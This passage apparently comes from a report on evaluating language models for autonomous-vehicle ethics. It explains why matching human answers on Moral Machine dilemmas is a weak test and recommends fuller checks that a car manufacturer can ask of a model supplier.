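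Such a comparison also would not show how the model behaves outside the dilemmas. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained two versions of GPT-4o on answers to economic games. One version learned to maximise its own payoff, and the other to balance self-interest against a concern for what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Both consistently chose to save more lives in Moral Machine dilemmas, so a test based only on who should survive would not have distinguished them. But when asked about buying a car that minimised deaths, the self-interested version became less willing if family members would be riding in it, while the other version's answers stayed the same.

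Matching human preferences also can't show that a model's choices are right, because agreement with the public measures social acceptability. LaCroix gave this reason against using dilemmas as benchmarks.

The manufacturer should therefore ask the supplier for all nine AMCEs instead of a single distance, and for the dilemmas and prompts that produced them. It should ask how often the model's answer changes when the two outcomes swap places. It should also test the model on direct choices between number and age, and on the uncertain risks its cars will face, with reasoning switched on if the cars will use it.
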